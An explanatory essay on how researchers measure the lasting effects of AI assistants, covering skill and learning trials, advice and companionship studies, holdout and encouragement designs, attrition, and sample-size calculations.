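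Suppose Ana has an interview next week and writes practice answers to likely questions. A recruiter would score her out of 10.

| How Ana prepares | Practice answers | Interview, on her own |
|---|---|---|
| Without an assistant | 6 | 6 |
| The assistant writes the answers | 8 | 5 |
| The assistant criticizes her answers | 8 | 7 |

Both ways of using the assistant add 2 points to her practice answers, but one lowers her interview score by a point and the other raises it by a point. In the last row, her score falls from 8 to 7 when she loses the assistant, but she is still better off, because she would have scored 6 if she had never used it. To measure the later effect, researchers have to compare people who had the assistant with people who didn't, at a time when neither group has it.

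### Taking the help away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems online. A randomly chosen 191 had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After the 12th problem, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

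On those last three problems, people who had used the sidebar version solved 57% and skipped 20%. The control group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

Much of that gap may come from the researchers' decision to exclude people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, because someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the AI's answers. If the excluded people would have solved 25% of the final problems, including them would lower the control group's score from 73% to 61% and the AI group's from 57% to 56%, shrinking the gap from 16 points to 5.

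Liu and colleagues corrected this problem in a second experiment with 667 people by basing exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. They excluded about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems (10% compared with 7%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had lost the AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. The evidence that people did worse after losing the AI is therefore fairly consistent, but the evidence that they gave up sooner is less so.

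At the end of the second experiment, participants reported how they had used the AI.

| Group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|
| No access to AI | 77% |
| Used AI mainly for answers | 65% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 76% |
| Had AI but didn't use it | 89% |

People chose how to use the AI, so the table doesn't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is harmless. In the last row, people who ignored the AI did 12 points better than the control group, although neither group had used it. Those who ignored it were probably more determined to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the first short test were similar.

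The overall gap doesn't mean that AI damaged anyone's ability, because the control group had just practised on a series of similar problems and most of the AI group had not. Some people may also have been annoyed to lose the AI, and they had no financial reason to try hard without it. The final problems came straight after the others, so the experiments can't show whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

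### Learning to code with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a skill closer to paid work. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of Python code that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone was asked to work as fast as possible and then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an assistant's work.

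The AI group didn't finish significantly faster either, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The control group ran into more errors and had to work out how to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how the group learned.

The researchers watched every screen recording and identified six ways of using the assistant. In three, people asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and their average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people relied on the assistant to write or fix the code, and their averages ranged from 24% to 39%. Only about 26 people were spread over the six patterns, so some averages come from just a few people. Participants also again chose their own approach.

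### A trial in which students learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit. In spring 2025 they brought 211 Middlebury College students into computer labs and gave each up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly assigned the students to two groups, one that could use AI tools and one that could use only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. All the students then took a short test without help. About a week later they returned for a longer test and a second essay, also without help.

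| Test | Average score without AI | Effect of earlier access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 56.3% | +6.7 points (0.27 standard deviations) |
| A week later | 49.5% | +5.1 points (0.27 standard deviations) |

The gain in standard deviations is the same in both rows because scores on the longer test were less spread out. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals running from just above zero to about 0.5. Students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, for example by looking things up. Contractor and Reyes calculate that the rule-breaking could explain at most about a third of the same-day gain.

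The essay results show why the timing of measurement matters. Essays that students wrote with AI were only slightly better than the control group's, and the difference could have been due to chance. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the students who had used it before wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. The overall quality of their essays was 0.20 standard deviations higher, though this estimate was also compatible with no effect.

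Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to separate students who worked with the AI, for example by asking it to explain a concept, from students who had it do the work. Students who had it do the work wrote much better essays than the control group on the day, by 0.54 standard deviations, but a week later their advantage was 0.02. On the tests, their advantage over the control group fell from 0.33 to 0.19, and the advantage of students who worked with the AI fell from 0.44 to 0.29. The later test results are too imprecise to show that one group retained more than the other.

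Unlike the programmers in METR's trial, these students judged the effect of AI quite well. Those who had used it thought it had raised their score by 3.8 points, while those who hadn't used it thought it would have raised theirs by 25.

### Why the results differ

| | Fractions, second experiment | Coding | Unfamiliar subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to try | Fixed pay | Instruction to finish quickly | Prize tickets for correct answers and good essays |
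| Common use of AI | Getting answers | Mixed | Explaining concepts |
| Unaided test | More fractions, immediately | Quiz on the new code, immediately | Knowledge of the subject, immediately and a week later |
| Effect on the test | −0.19 standard deviations | −0.74 | +0.27 |

Whether the benefit lasts probably depends partly on whether AI replaced the activity that the test measured. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem skips the practice that would help with the next one. A student who lets AI draft part of an essay on carbon capture skips some writing, but can still learn the facts by reading. In the Middlebury trial, students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching.

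Students with AI spent as long on the task as the others, but this may have been because the session had a fixed length and they had nothing else to do. Contractor and Reyes warn that students at home often use AI to finish early. If Ana learns 10% more per minute with an assistant but studies for 30 minutes instead of 60, she learns 45% less in total (1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55).

None of these three trials varied the task, the incentive or the form of help separately, so the explanation is an inference. An experiment in high-school mathematics gives better evidence on the form of help, because it compared two versions of an assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades in an exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades but did not lower exam grades, so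 practice grades alone would not have revealed the harm from the ordinary interface.

Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 randomized experiments, which averaged a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Many of those experiments tested specially designed tutors or teacher-led lessons, so the average doesn't show what happens when students use an ordinary chatbot as they please.

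### Encouragement and guidance

In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) ran two randomized trials in an econometrics course at a Chilean university, using a version of ChatGPT built around the course materials. Before the midterm exam, a random third of the students received emails encouraging them to use it. The share who had used it rose from about 51% to 62%, but midterm grades rose by only 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.28.

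Before the final exam, students were randomized again, and about half received emails on how to use the assistant. The emails suggested treating it as a tutor, asking it for practice questions and step-by-step reasoning, and checking its answers. Final-exam results rose by 0.21 standard deviations (interval about 0.02 to 0.41), and the pass rate rose by about 12 percentage points from 65%. Among students whose exam had both written and multiple-choice questions, the improvement came from the written answers.

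This is good evidence that the guidance helped, but weaker evidence that guidance works better than encouragement, because the two intervals overlap heavily and students had more at stake in the final. The trials also can't show whether students would have learned more without AI, since both groups could use it throughout and 95% of those without guidance used some AI tool. Part of the benefit may have come from general revision advice, such as doing practice questions, which could help even a student who never used the assistant.

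Work done with an AI assistant is weak evidence of learning, as a larger trial shows. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) asked 1,053 first-year university students to recommend ways of promoting their university's merchandise shop. Access to ChatGPT raised the score of their proposals by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from 2.09. The researchers, some of whom work for OpenAI, didn't test the students later without ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether students had learned anything lasting. The evidence is also less precise than the number of students suggests, because the researchers randomized 13 whole classes instead of individuals.

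### Skill over months

A few studies have followed people for longer. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which practising patent lawyers used AI and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers did better on that task than the control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly, so some may have learned from the AI while others let it do work they would otherwise have learned from.

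When the AI assistant at one call centre failed, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. This suggests they had learned from it, although some of the improvement may have come from spending longer in the job. Evidence from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, suggests that using AI can instead weaken people's skills. After clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. A change in patients or workload over the same period could account for part of the fall.

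*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that ordinary usage records mostly show people using skills they already have, while controlled studies can measure new skills but not on the scale at which people now use AI. Yao tried to address both problems with the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Users whose records looked more like AI-assisted work, with more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections, improved slightly less after ChatGPT came out. But among recent users who reached an international contest that bans AI, a larger shift towards this pattern was associated with higher team scores. Yao couldn't see who had used AI, and programmers may solve more problems at the first attempt because they pick easier ones.

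### Advice that people follow

For personal advice, the later outcomes to measure are what people do and how their lives go. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 adults by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Each person was randomly assigned to one of nine conditions and talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. In eight conditions, people discussed a question about their health, career or relationships. These conditions differed in whether the model was told to emphasize safety, whether it had to give concrete steps, and whether it could see personal information about the user. In the ninth, people talked about a hobby or interest.

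Two to three weeks after the conversation, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal question reported following the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. They were almost as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice about small matters. Yet their well-being was practically the same as the hobby group's, with an estimated difference of −0.02 on the study's combined scale (interval −0.07 to 0.04). Right after the conversation, it had been slightly lower than the hobby group's, by 0.09, perhaps because talking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby.

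People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than people who didn't. The same was true in the hobby group, so the difference probably reflects the kind of person who follows advice, or who tells researchers what they seem to want to hear.

In the trial, discussing a personal problem with this AI was no better for general well-being than discussing a hobby with it. This doesn't show that the advice was useless, because everyone chatted with the AI and the hobby group also received plenty of suggestions. A broad measure of mood, sleep and social life also may not detect the benefit of one good suggestion. If the AI persuaded Ana to ask for a deadline in writing, she might avoid a dispute at work without feeling any happier three weeks later. To detect that benefit, researchers would have to ask what happened with the problem she had discussed.

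When the model had access to personal information, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and their later well-being was 0.05 higher. They were still no better off than the hobby group.

### A month with a friendly AI

Studies that measure happiness right after a chat tend to look more encouraging. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that people were happier immediately after talking to a chatbot than after journaling about the same topics, especially when the topic was painful, such as guilt. The study didn't check whether the difference lasted.

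In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer ones expressed emotions, joked, and behaved as if they wanted a relationship with the user. The researchers randomly assigned participants to these versions and to conversations about either personal matters or politics.

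At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the others. The relationship-seeking versions also improved people's mood more after each chat, but this effect faded over the month. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the two at any stage.

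People grew more attached to the AI even as they enjoyed it less. Those with the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet at the end of the month, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being) or to social health (loneliness and social contact). The 95% interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average benefit or harm was probably small.

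That interval applies only to the difference between warm and cold AI, not to a month of daily chats compared with none. Another 1,506 people talked to the AI just once, and a month later their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed personal matters every weekday. But the researchers recruited the two groups for separate studies rather than assigning people to them at random. The participants were also ordinary adults paid to take part, and the effects might differ for someone who is isolated or in crisis.

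### What to measure, and when

The right outcome to measure depends on when the person will have to manage without the assistant. Ana can probably use one whenever she writes a letter, so a small loss in her unaided letter-writing may not matter much, and a trial should follow what happens to her applications. She can't use one in an interview, so a trial of interview practice should test her without the assistant. Programmers and doctors may always have AI at work, but they still need enough skill to notice when it is wrong, so a useful test for them would include cases where the AI makes mistakes.

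For learning, a test on the same day is too early, because people forget. In a week, the Middlebury students without AI lost about 7 points, and the gain from AI shrank by about a quarter, from 6.7 points to 5.1. If the gain kept shrinking at that rate, only about 2 points would be left a month after the lesson, but the estimates are so imprecise that it may not have shrunk at all. A second test after a month or a term would help settle this. For mood and companionship, a trial needs several weeks of repeated use, because the first conversation was a poor guide to the twentieth.

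Waiting longer to measure also creates problems, because people in the control group start using AI, other events add noise, and the model becomes out of date. Researchers can limit these problems by measuring at several points, and naming the most important one in advance so they can't later choose whichever date gives the best result.

### People who drop out

The longer a trial lasts, the more people leave it. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but it can't keep them comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each. Suppose an assistant has no effect on well-being. In both groups, half of the people end up with a score of 70 and half with a score of 50, so the true average is 60. In the control group, 90% of people answer the final survey, whatever their score. In the assistant group, 90% of the happier people answer but only 60% of the unhappier ones,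 because some have lost patience with the app and everything connected with it. For every 100 people in that group, 45 happier and 30 unhappier ones remain, and their average is

(45 × 70 + 30 × 50) ÷ 75 = 62

The assistant appears to have raised well-being by 2 points. The difference in response rates, 75% versus 90%, would be a reason to doubt that result, but equal rates don't guarantee a fair comparison. If the control group had lost unhappy people and the assistant group had lost the same number of happy ones, the response rates would match and the assistant would appear to have done harm.

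Researchers can check how much the missing people could matter by assuming the worst case for them. In the advice trial, about 95% of people returned. If none of the missing people who had discussed a personal question followed the advice, and all of the missing people in the hobby group did, the difference in following advice would fall from 16 points to about 10, so drop-out can't account for all of it. Drop-out can distort small effects much more easily. If 5% of one group is missing, and those people are one standard deviation unhappier than the rest, the group's average will look about 0.05 standard deviations too high. That is as large as the biggest effect on emotional health still consistent with the results of the friendly AI trial, and 11% of that trial's participants didn't finish.

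Preventing drop-out works better than correcting for it. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending one session and $50 for attending both, and 96.7% of them came back. The follow-up should include people who stopped using the assistant, since they may be the ones it didn't help. Researchers can use records such as exam grades to track people who no longer answer surveys. Any exclusions should depend only on information from before the assistant was available, as in the second fractions experiment.

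## How can an assistant be withheld at random from some of its users?

Usage records, ratings and users' own estimates don't show how users would have done without the assistant. A company can find out by switching the assistant off for a few randomly chosen users, called the holdout, and recording how they get on. eBay did much the same when it stopped its ads in some regions. Shoppers hardly notice a missing ad, but people who lose an assistant may refuse to take part, open a rival one or get help from a colleague who still has the assistant.

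### Setting up the experiment

Suppose a jobs website has an assistant that drafts cover letters, and its managers want to know whether it helps people find work. They could decide at random whether to offer the assistant for each letter. This would produce the most data, but someone who gets help with Monday's letter can copy the best paragraph into Tuesday's. Randomizing by person instead avoids this problem. But if two people apply for the same job, the one with the assistant may get it because of a better letter, and people without the assistant would then do worse than if nobody had it.

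Randomizing whole towns would keep most competitors in the same group, but the result would be less precise because people in one town share a local economy. If each town has m job seekers and a share r of the variation in outcomes lies between towns, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many people as one that randomizes individuals to reach the same precision. With 1,000 job seekers per town and only 1% of the variation between towns, it needs about 11 times as many.

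The managers also have to choose what the holdout gets instead. *The Missing Arm*, a blog post on testing AI products, distinguishes removing a feature, replacing it with something simpler that doesn't use AI, and replacing it with a cheaper model. On the jobs website, the holdout would get an empty text box, template letters or a weaker assistant.

Withholding the assistant from newcomers measures a different effect from taking it away from existing users, who may be out of practice at working without it. In the earlier example, Ana's letters improved by 1 point when she started using an assistant, but would have dropped by 3 points if she had lost it a year later.

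The outcome should be something the website can measure in the same way for both groups, such as whether a person has found work. Three months might be long enough for employers to reply. The managers should choose the outcome and the time period before the trial starts. A computer then assigns each account to a group at random and keeps it in that group on every visit. At the end, the analysts compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including people who had the assistant and never opened it. Dropping those people would leave only the keener job seekers in the group with the assistant.

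### Why comparing two versions isn't enough

Most companies with an assistant already run randomized tests, but these usually compare a new version with an old one. Suppose 55% of job seekers find work with the old version and 56% with the new one. If 50% would have found work with no assistant, both versions help, but if 60% would have, both do harm, and the new one does slightly less. The test shows the same 1-point improvement in either case, however many users it includes.

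A company may have compared its assistant with no assistant only once, at launch. *The Missing Arm* points out that this result goes out of date as the model, the product and the users change, and recommends repeating the comparison on a schedule. It also advises teams to agree beforehand what they will do if the assistant adds nothing, since they will be tempted to explain that result away.

### From the offer to its use

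Some people given access to the assistant will ignore it, and some in the holdout will use another one. Suppose 60% of job seekers given access use an assistant, compared with 20% of the holdout. Three months later, 54% of those given access and 50% of the holdout have found work. The intention-to-treat effect, which compares the groups as assigned, is 4 percentage points.

Access changed whether people used an assistant for only 40% of them (60 − 20). If it made no difference to anyone else, those people must account for the whole 4 points:

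effect on people whose use changed = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in use = 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10 points

This calculation depends on several assumptions besides random assignment:

- Access really did change how many people used an assistant. Dividing by a difference close to zero gives a meaningless number.
- Access affected people only by changing their use. If the website also sent that group tips on interviews, the formula would credit the assistant with the effect of the tips.
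- Nobody did the reverse of what the trial intended, for example by trying an assistant only because the website had taken one away.
- One person's assignment didn't affect another person's result.

The 10 points apply only to the people whose use changed. The 20% who would find an assistant anyway might gain more, and the 40% who ignored it might have gained less from using it.

The trial of Microsoft's Copilot shows how much the definition of "use" matters. Workers who received a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those who didn't, from an average of 11.7. Dillon and colleagues also estimate that using Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week. The two figures imply that licences raised the share of such regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.3 ÷ 3.6). But the larger figure assumes that licences did nothing for people who used Copilot less often.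 If people who used it in a third of the weeks, for example, also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high. If any use at all counts, the estimated effect is only slightly above 1.3 hours, since over 90% of the workers with licences tried Copilot at least once. A firm deciding whether to buy licences for similar staff should use the 1.3-hour figure, because it will also pay for the people who rarely use them.

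### How many people a holdout needs

A common rule of thumb for the size of a trial is

people needed per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

A trial with this many people has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect at the usual 5% level. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of trials to get a significant result. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages.

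Incomplete use makes the need grow quickly, because it shrinks the effect and the formula squares the effect.

| Effect on people whose use changes | Difference in use between groups | Intention-to-treat effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 100 points | 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 30 points | 0.03 | about 17,800 |
| 0.1 | 11 points | 0.011 | about 132,000 |

Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by also measuring the outcome before the trial. If people's earlier results correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier results roughly halves the number needed (1 − 0.7² = 0.51).

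A company can also keep its holdout small. When the group with the assistant is enormous, its average is known almost exactly, so the holdout needs only about 8 ÷ (effect)² people, with the effect measured in standard deviations. That is 800 people for an effect of 0.1. Whether a 1% holdout is large enough depends on how many users the company has, although *The Missing Arm* calls it statistically useless for most AI features. With 20,000 users, it contains 200 people and can detect an effect of about 0.2, and with 10 million, it contains 100,000 people and can detect an effect of about 0.009.

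Advertisers have found that even very large trials can be too small to detect a profitable effect. If a profitable campaign raises average spending by 35 cents and the standard deviation is $75, the effect is 0.0047 standard deviations, so the rule calls for about 735,000 people per group. Lewis and colleagues calculate that a trial with 200,000 customers in total would miss such an effect 74% of the time, even with a more lenient test of significance.

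In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) examined 25 advertising experiments by American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of people, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser whose best estimate was a 20% profit might be unable to rule out a 30% loss or a 70% profit. According to a World Bank blog post about the research, only 10 of the 25 experiments were large enough to detect whether the ads had any effect, and only 3 could distinguish a zero return from a 50% return.

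Trials of assistants can often be much smaller. Relative to the effects researchers hope to find, exam marks vary less from person to person than spending at one shop does. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is typical of the learning trials, takes about 400 people per group. But trials of rare outcomes must be large, like the advertisers' trials. In the Kenyan clinics, where treatment failed for about 2% of patients, detecting 5 fewer failures per 1,000 would take roughly 12,000 patients per group, and more if the researchers randomized clinicians instead of patients.

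### Encouraging people instead of withholding

A company or school that can't withhold an assistant can leave it open to everyone and encourage a random group to use it. In the first econometrics trial, Gallegos sent emails encouraging students to use the course assistant because the university's rules didn't allow restricting access to it.

Dividing the rise in midterm grades (0.05 standard deviations) by the rise in use (11 points, or 0.11) gives an effect of nearly half a standard deviation for students whom the emails persuaded to use the assistant. That would be a very large benefit, but the estimate is very uncertain. The same division widens the 95% interval for the effect on grades from (−0.17, 0.28) to roughly (−1.6, 2.5), and even this is too narrow because the 11-point change in use is also uncertain. With about 300 students, the trial was far too small to show whether the assistant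 helped those who took it up.

Strengthening the encouragement would help more than adding a few students. For example, a company could give a random group a free subscription or an hour of training. But training may improve people's work even if they never open the assistant, as the study advice in the second econometrics trial may have done.

Encouragement also measures the effect only on people who use the assistant because of the email. It leaves out the keenest users, who would use the assistant anyway, and the most reluctant, who ignore the email. The result is useful to a school deciding whether to promote an assistant, but not to a regulator who wants to know how it affects its heaviest users.

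### Recording when the assistant would have appeared

Advertisers have another way to deal with people who never see the ad. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) describes a system that logs each time the advertiser's ad would have won the auction for someone in the control group. That person sees the next ad in line instead, as in the Facebook experiments. Analysts can then compare people who saw the ad with people who would have seen it, and leave out everyone else.

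The log can make a trial much smaller. Suppose only 3% of the people in a trial would ever see the ad. Comparing whole groups dilutes the effect to 3% of its size, so the trial needs about 1,100 times as many people as it would if everyone saw the ad. With the log, analysts can compare only the people who would see the ad, so the trial needs about 33 times as many people, which is 3% of the number needed to compare whole groups.

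The method works only if the system treats both groups alike. Website owners reject some ads at the last moment, for example because they block certain advertisers, and nobody can observe which ads they would have rejected for the control group. Johnson and colleagues therefore ran the same simulated auction for both groups and compared the people in each group who were predicted to see the ad. They then divided the difference by the share of those people in the treatment group who actually saw it, which was 99.9% in their main example. There, an online sports shop advertised to people who had already looked at its products. The ads raised sales by about 11%, so even ads aimed at likely buyers can cause extra purchases.

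Some AI features, such as suggested replies, email summaries and code completions, appear without the user asking for them. A company could run the software for everyone, hide the results from the holdout group and log each time the software produces one. Analysts would count each user's outcomes from the first logged result, because after that the feature may change what people do and therefore how often it appears.

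A chat window is harder to withhold because people decide when to open it. A company could log when someone in the holdout group clicks the button, then tell them the assistant is unavailable. But they would know they were missing something and might immediately use a rival assistant.

### Hiding Google's AI summaries

Outsiders can run a holdout without the company's help. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the AI-written summaries that Google places on many results pages. In January 2026 they recruited Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser and paid them to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed each summary before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual.

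The extension also recorded when it had removed a summary, so the researchers could compare the searches in each group for which Google had produced one, much as advertisers do with ghost ads. These made up about 42% of searches.

| | With summaries | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search, where Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click, where Google produced a summary | 72% | 54% |
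| Clicks to other websites per search, where Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The summaries reduced clicks by about 38% on the searches where they appeared. The small difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, which is reassuring because the extension changed nothing on those searches. The two groups also made about the same number of searches.

The summaries made no detectable difference to the people searching. Both groups' ratings averaged 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5 for satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. More than 95% in each group hadn't noticed a change or weren't sure, so people's beliefs about AI can't easily explain the result.

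Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take traffic from publishers without measurably improving users' experience. That is a fair description of the ratings, but a study with groups of this size would often fail to detect an effect smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Ratings also don't measure whether people found correct answers or how long it took them. People without summaries may have spent more time opening websites.

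For a third group of 295 people, the extension instead sent all searches to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Many uninstalled the extension, and some installed other software to get around it. Those who stayed gave ratings between 2.9 and 3.2, and those who left were probably even less satisfied. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because so many people left that the remaining ones were no longer comparable with the other groups.

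### When people refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) ran into a similar problem when it tried to repeat the trial in which AI had slowed experienced programmers down. The new trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomized whether they could use AI on each one.

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% interval |
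|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. More basically, METR considers the figures unreliable because developers avoided working without AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged people too.

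Developers can change a trial's result by holding back a few tasks. Suppose a developer has five tasks that AI shortens from 10 hours to 9 each, and five that it shortens from 20 hours to 2 each. If she submits only the first five, the trial will show that AI saves 10% of her time. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts her work from 150 hours to 55, a saving of 63%.

In this example, random assignment still works, and the 10% is correct for the tasks in the trial. A different problem arose when some developers left tasks unfinished after learning that they couldn't use AI on them. One developer finished none of these tasks. If people abandon the hardest ones, the remaining tasks are easier than the tasks with AI, so the comparison itself is biased and AI looks less useful than it is.

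Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Others produced work of different quality with and without AI. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates. The absence of some developers and tasks supports that view, but errors in recording time could make the estimates too high or too low.

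METR lists six other ways to study the question. Some of the drawbacks below come from METR, and others are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Alternative | What it would improve | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | Fewer people would refuse or hold back tasks | A few unusual days may not represent normal work |
| Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing | Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks | More developers may refuse, and the estimate is less precise |
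| Giving everyone the same fixed tasks | Developers couldn't choose which tasks to include | The tasks may not resemble their own work |
| Studying records, such as code and transcripts | Nobody has to give up AI | Selection bias |
| Questionnaires, perhaps with records of how people spend their time | Cheap, and nobody has to give up AI | People may misjudge the benefit |
| Testing AI agents by themselves | No need for human participants | Doesn't show how people's work changes |

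Only the first three withhold AI at random. Fixed tasks probably give the cleanest results, but those results may not apply to the large, messy projects where developers now say AI helps most.

METR could also keep its original design but forbid AI on one task in ten instead of one in two. Developers would then have less reason to refuse or to hide their most tedious work. The uneven split would require about 2.8 times as many tasks for the same precision, but that may be reasonable if developers then include the tasks that are now missing.

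### Paying people to stop

Researchers can also pay existing users to give up AI for a while. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They asked 306 of them, chosen at random, to avoid AI assistants for two weeks, and the other 319 to avoid them for one day. Because both groups spent some time without AI, their experiences of the study were more alike. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

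Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations (95% interval about 0.01 to 0.19), and reported meeting people in person more often. Their mood, general well-being and working hours didn't detectably change. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked an assistant.

This is evidence of a drawback that wouldn't appear in any record of finished tasks. It doesn't show that the participants were better off without AI overall, because the researchers measured how long people worked and not how much they got done, and people without AI could have finished less in the same time.

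The loneliness result is also uncertain. Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break from AI to do them good. After two weeks, 86% of the abstaining group answered the survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the abstaining group stood to receive an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. Drop-out could explain the whole effect only if the extra people who left the one-day group had become less lonely, relative to those who stayed, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. That would be a big change in two weeks, so drop-out could more plausibly explain part of the effect.

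Two weeks after the abstaining group could use AI again, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other group. They said they were using AI less, but among people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was not statistically significant.

The study included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, asked Americans in March 2026 what they would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The median was $11.40, but the mean was $124.50 because some people wanted far more than others. Paying $40 a week is enough for most people but is likely to exclude those who depend on AI most or get the most from it. METR's trial lost the same kind of people.

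### Rival assistants and other leaks

When people in the holdout switch to a rival assistant, the trial also needs many more participants. Suppose an assistant improves people's work by 0.2 standard deviations, but 60% of the holdout switch to one that is just as good. The difference between the groups falls to 0.08, and the number of people needed per group rises from 400 to 2,500.

Researchers can prevent switching more easily for an hour than for a month. When Contractor and Reyes tested how well students learned with and without AI, two supervisors in each computer lab watched the screens and recorded any rule-breaking on a seating plan. Such checks are weaker online. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes a writing experiment that asked participants to work in full-screen mode and restricted copying and pasting, but acknowledges that they could still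 have used AI on another device. Zhao and colleagues could see ChatGPT messages from any device, but relied on people's honesty about using other assistants on their phones.

In a long trial, it is often more practical to let people switch to a rival assistant and record how many do. Analysts can then report the effect of withholding this assistant. If the groups differ enough in their use of any assistant, analysts can also estimate the effect of using one, assuming that the rival is about as good.

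The benefit can also spread from one group to the other. In the second trial by Gallegos, 35% of the students who weren't supposed to receive the guidance said they had seen it anyway, about half of them through classmates. If the guidance helped them too, the trial understated its benefit. Competition for the same vacancies, as at the jobs website, would make a trial overstate the benefit.

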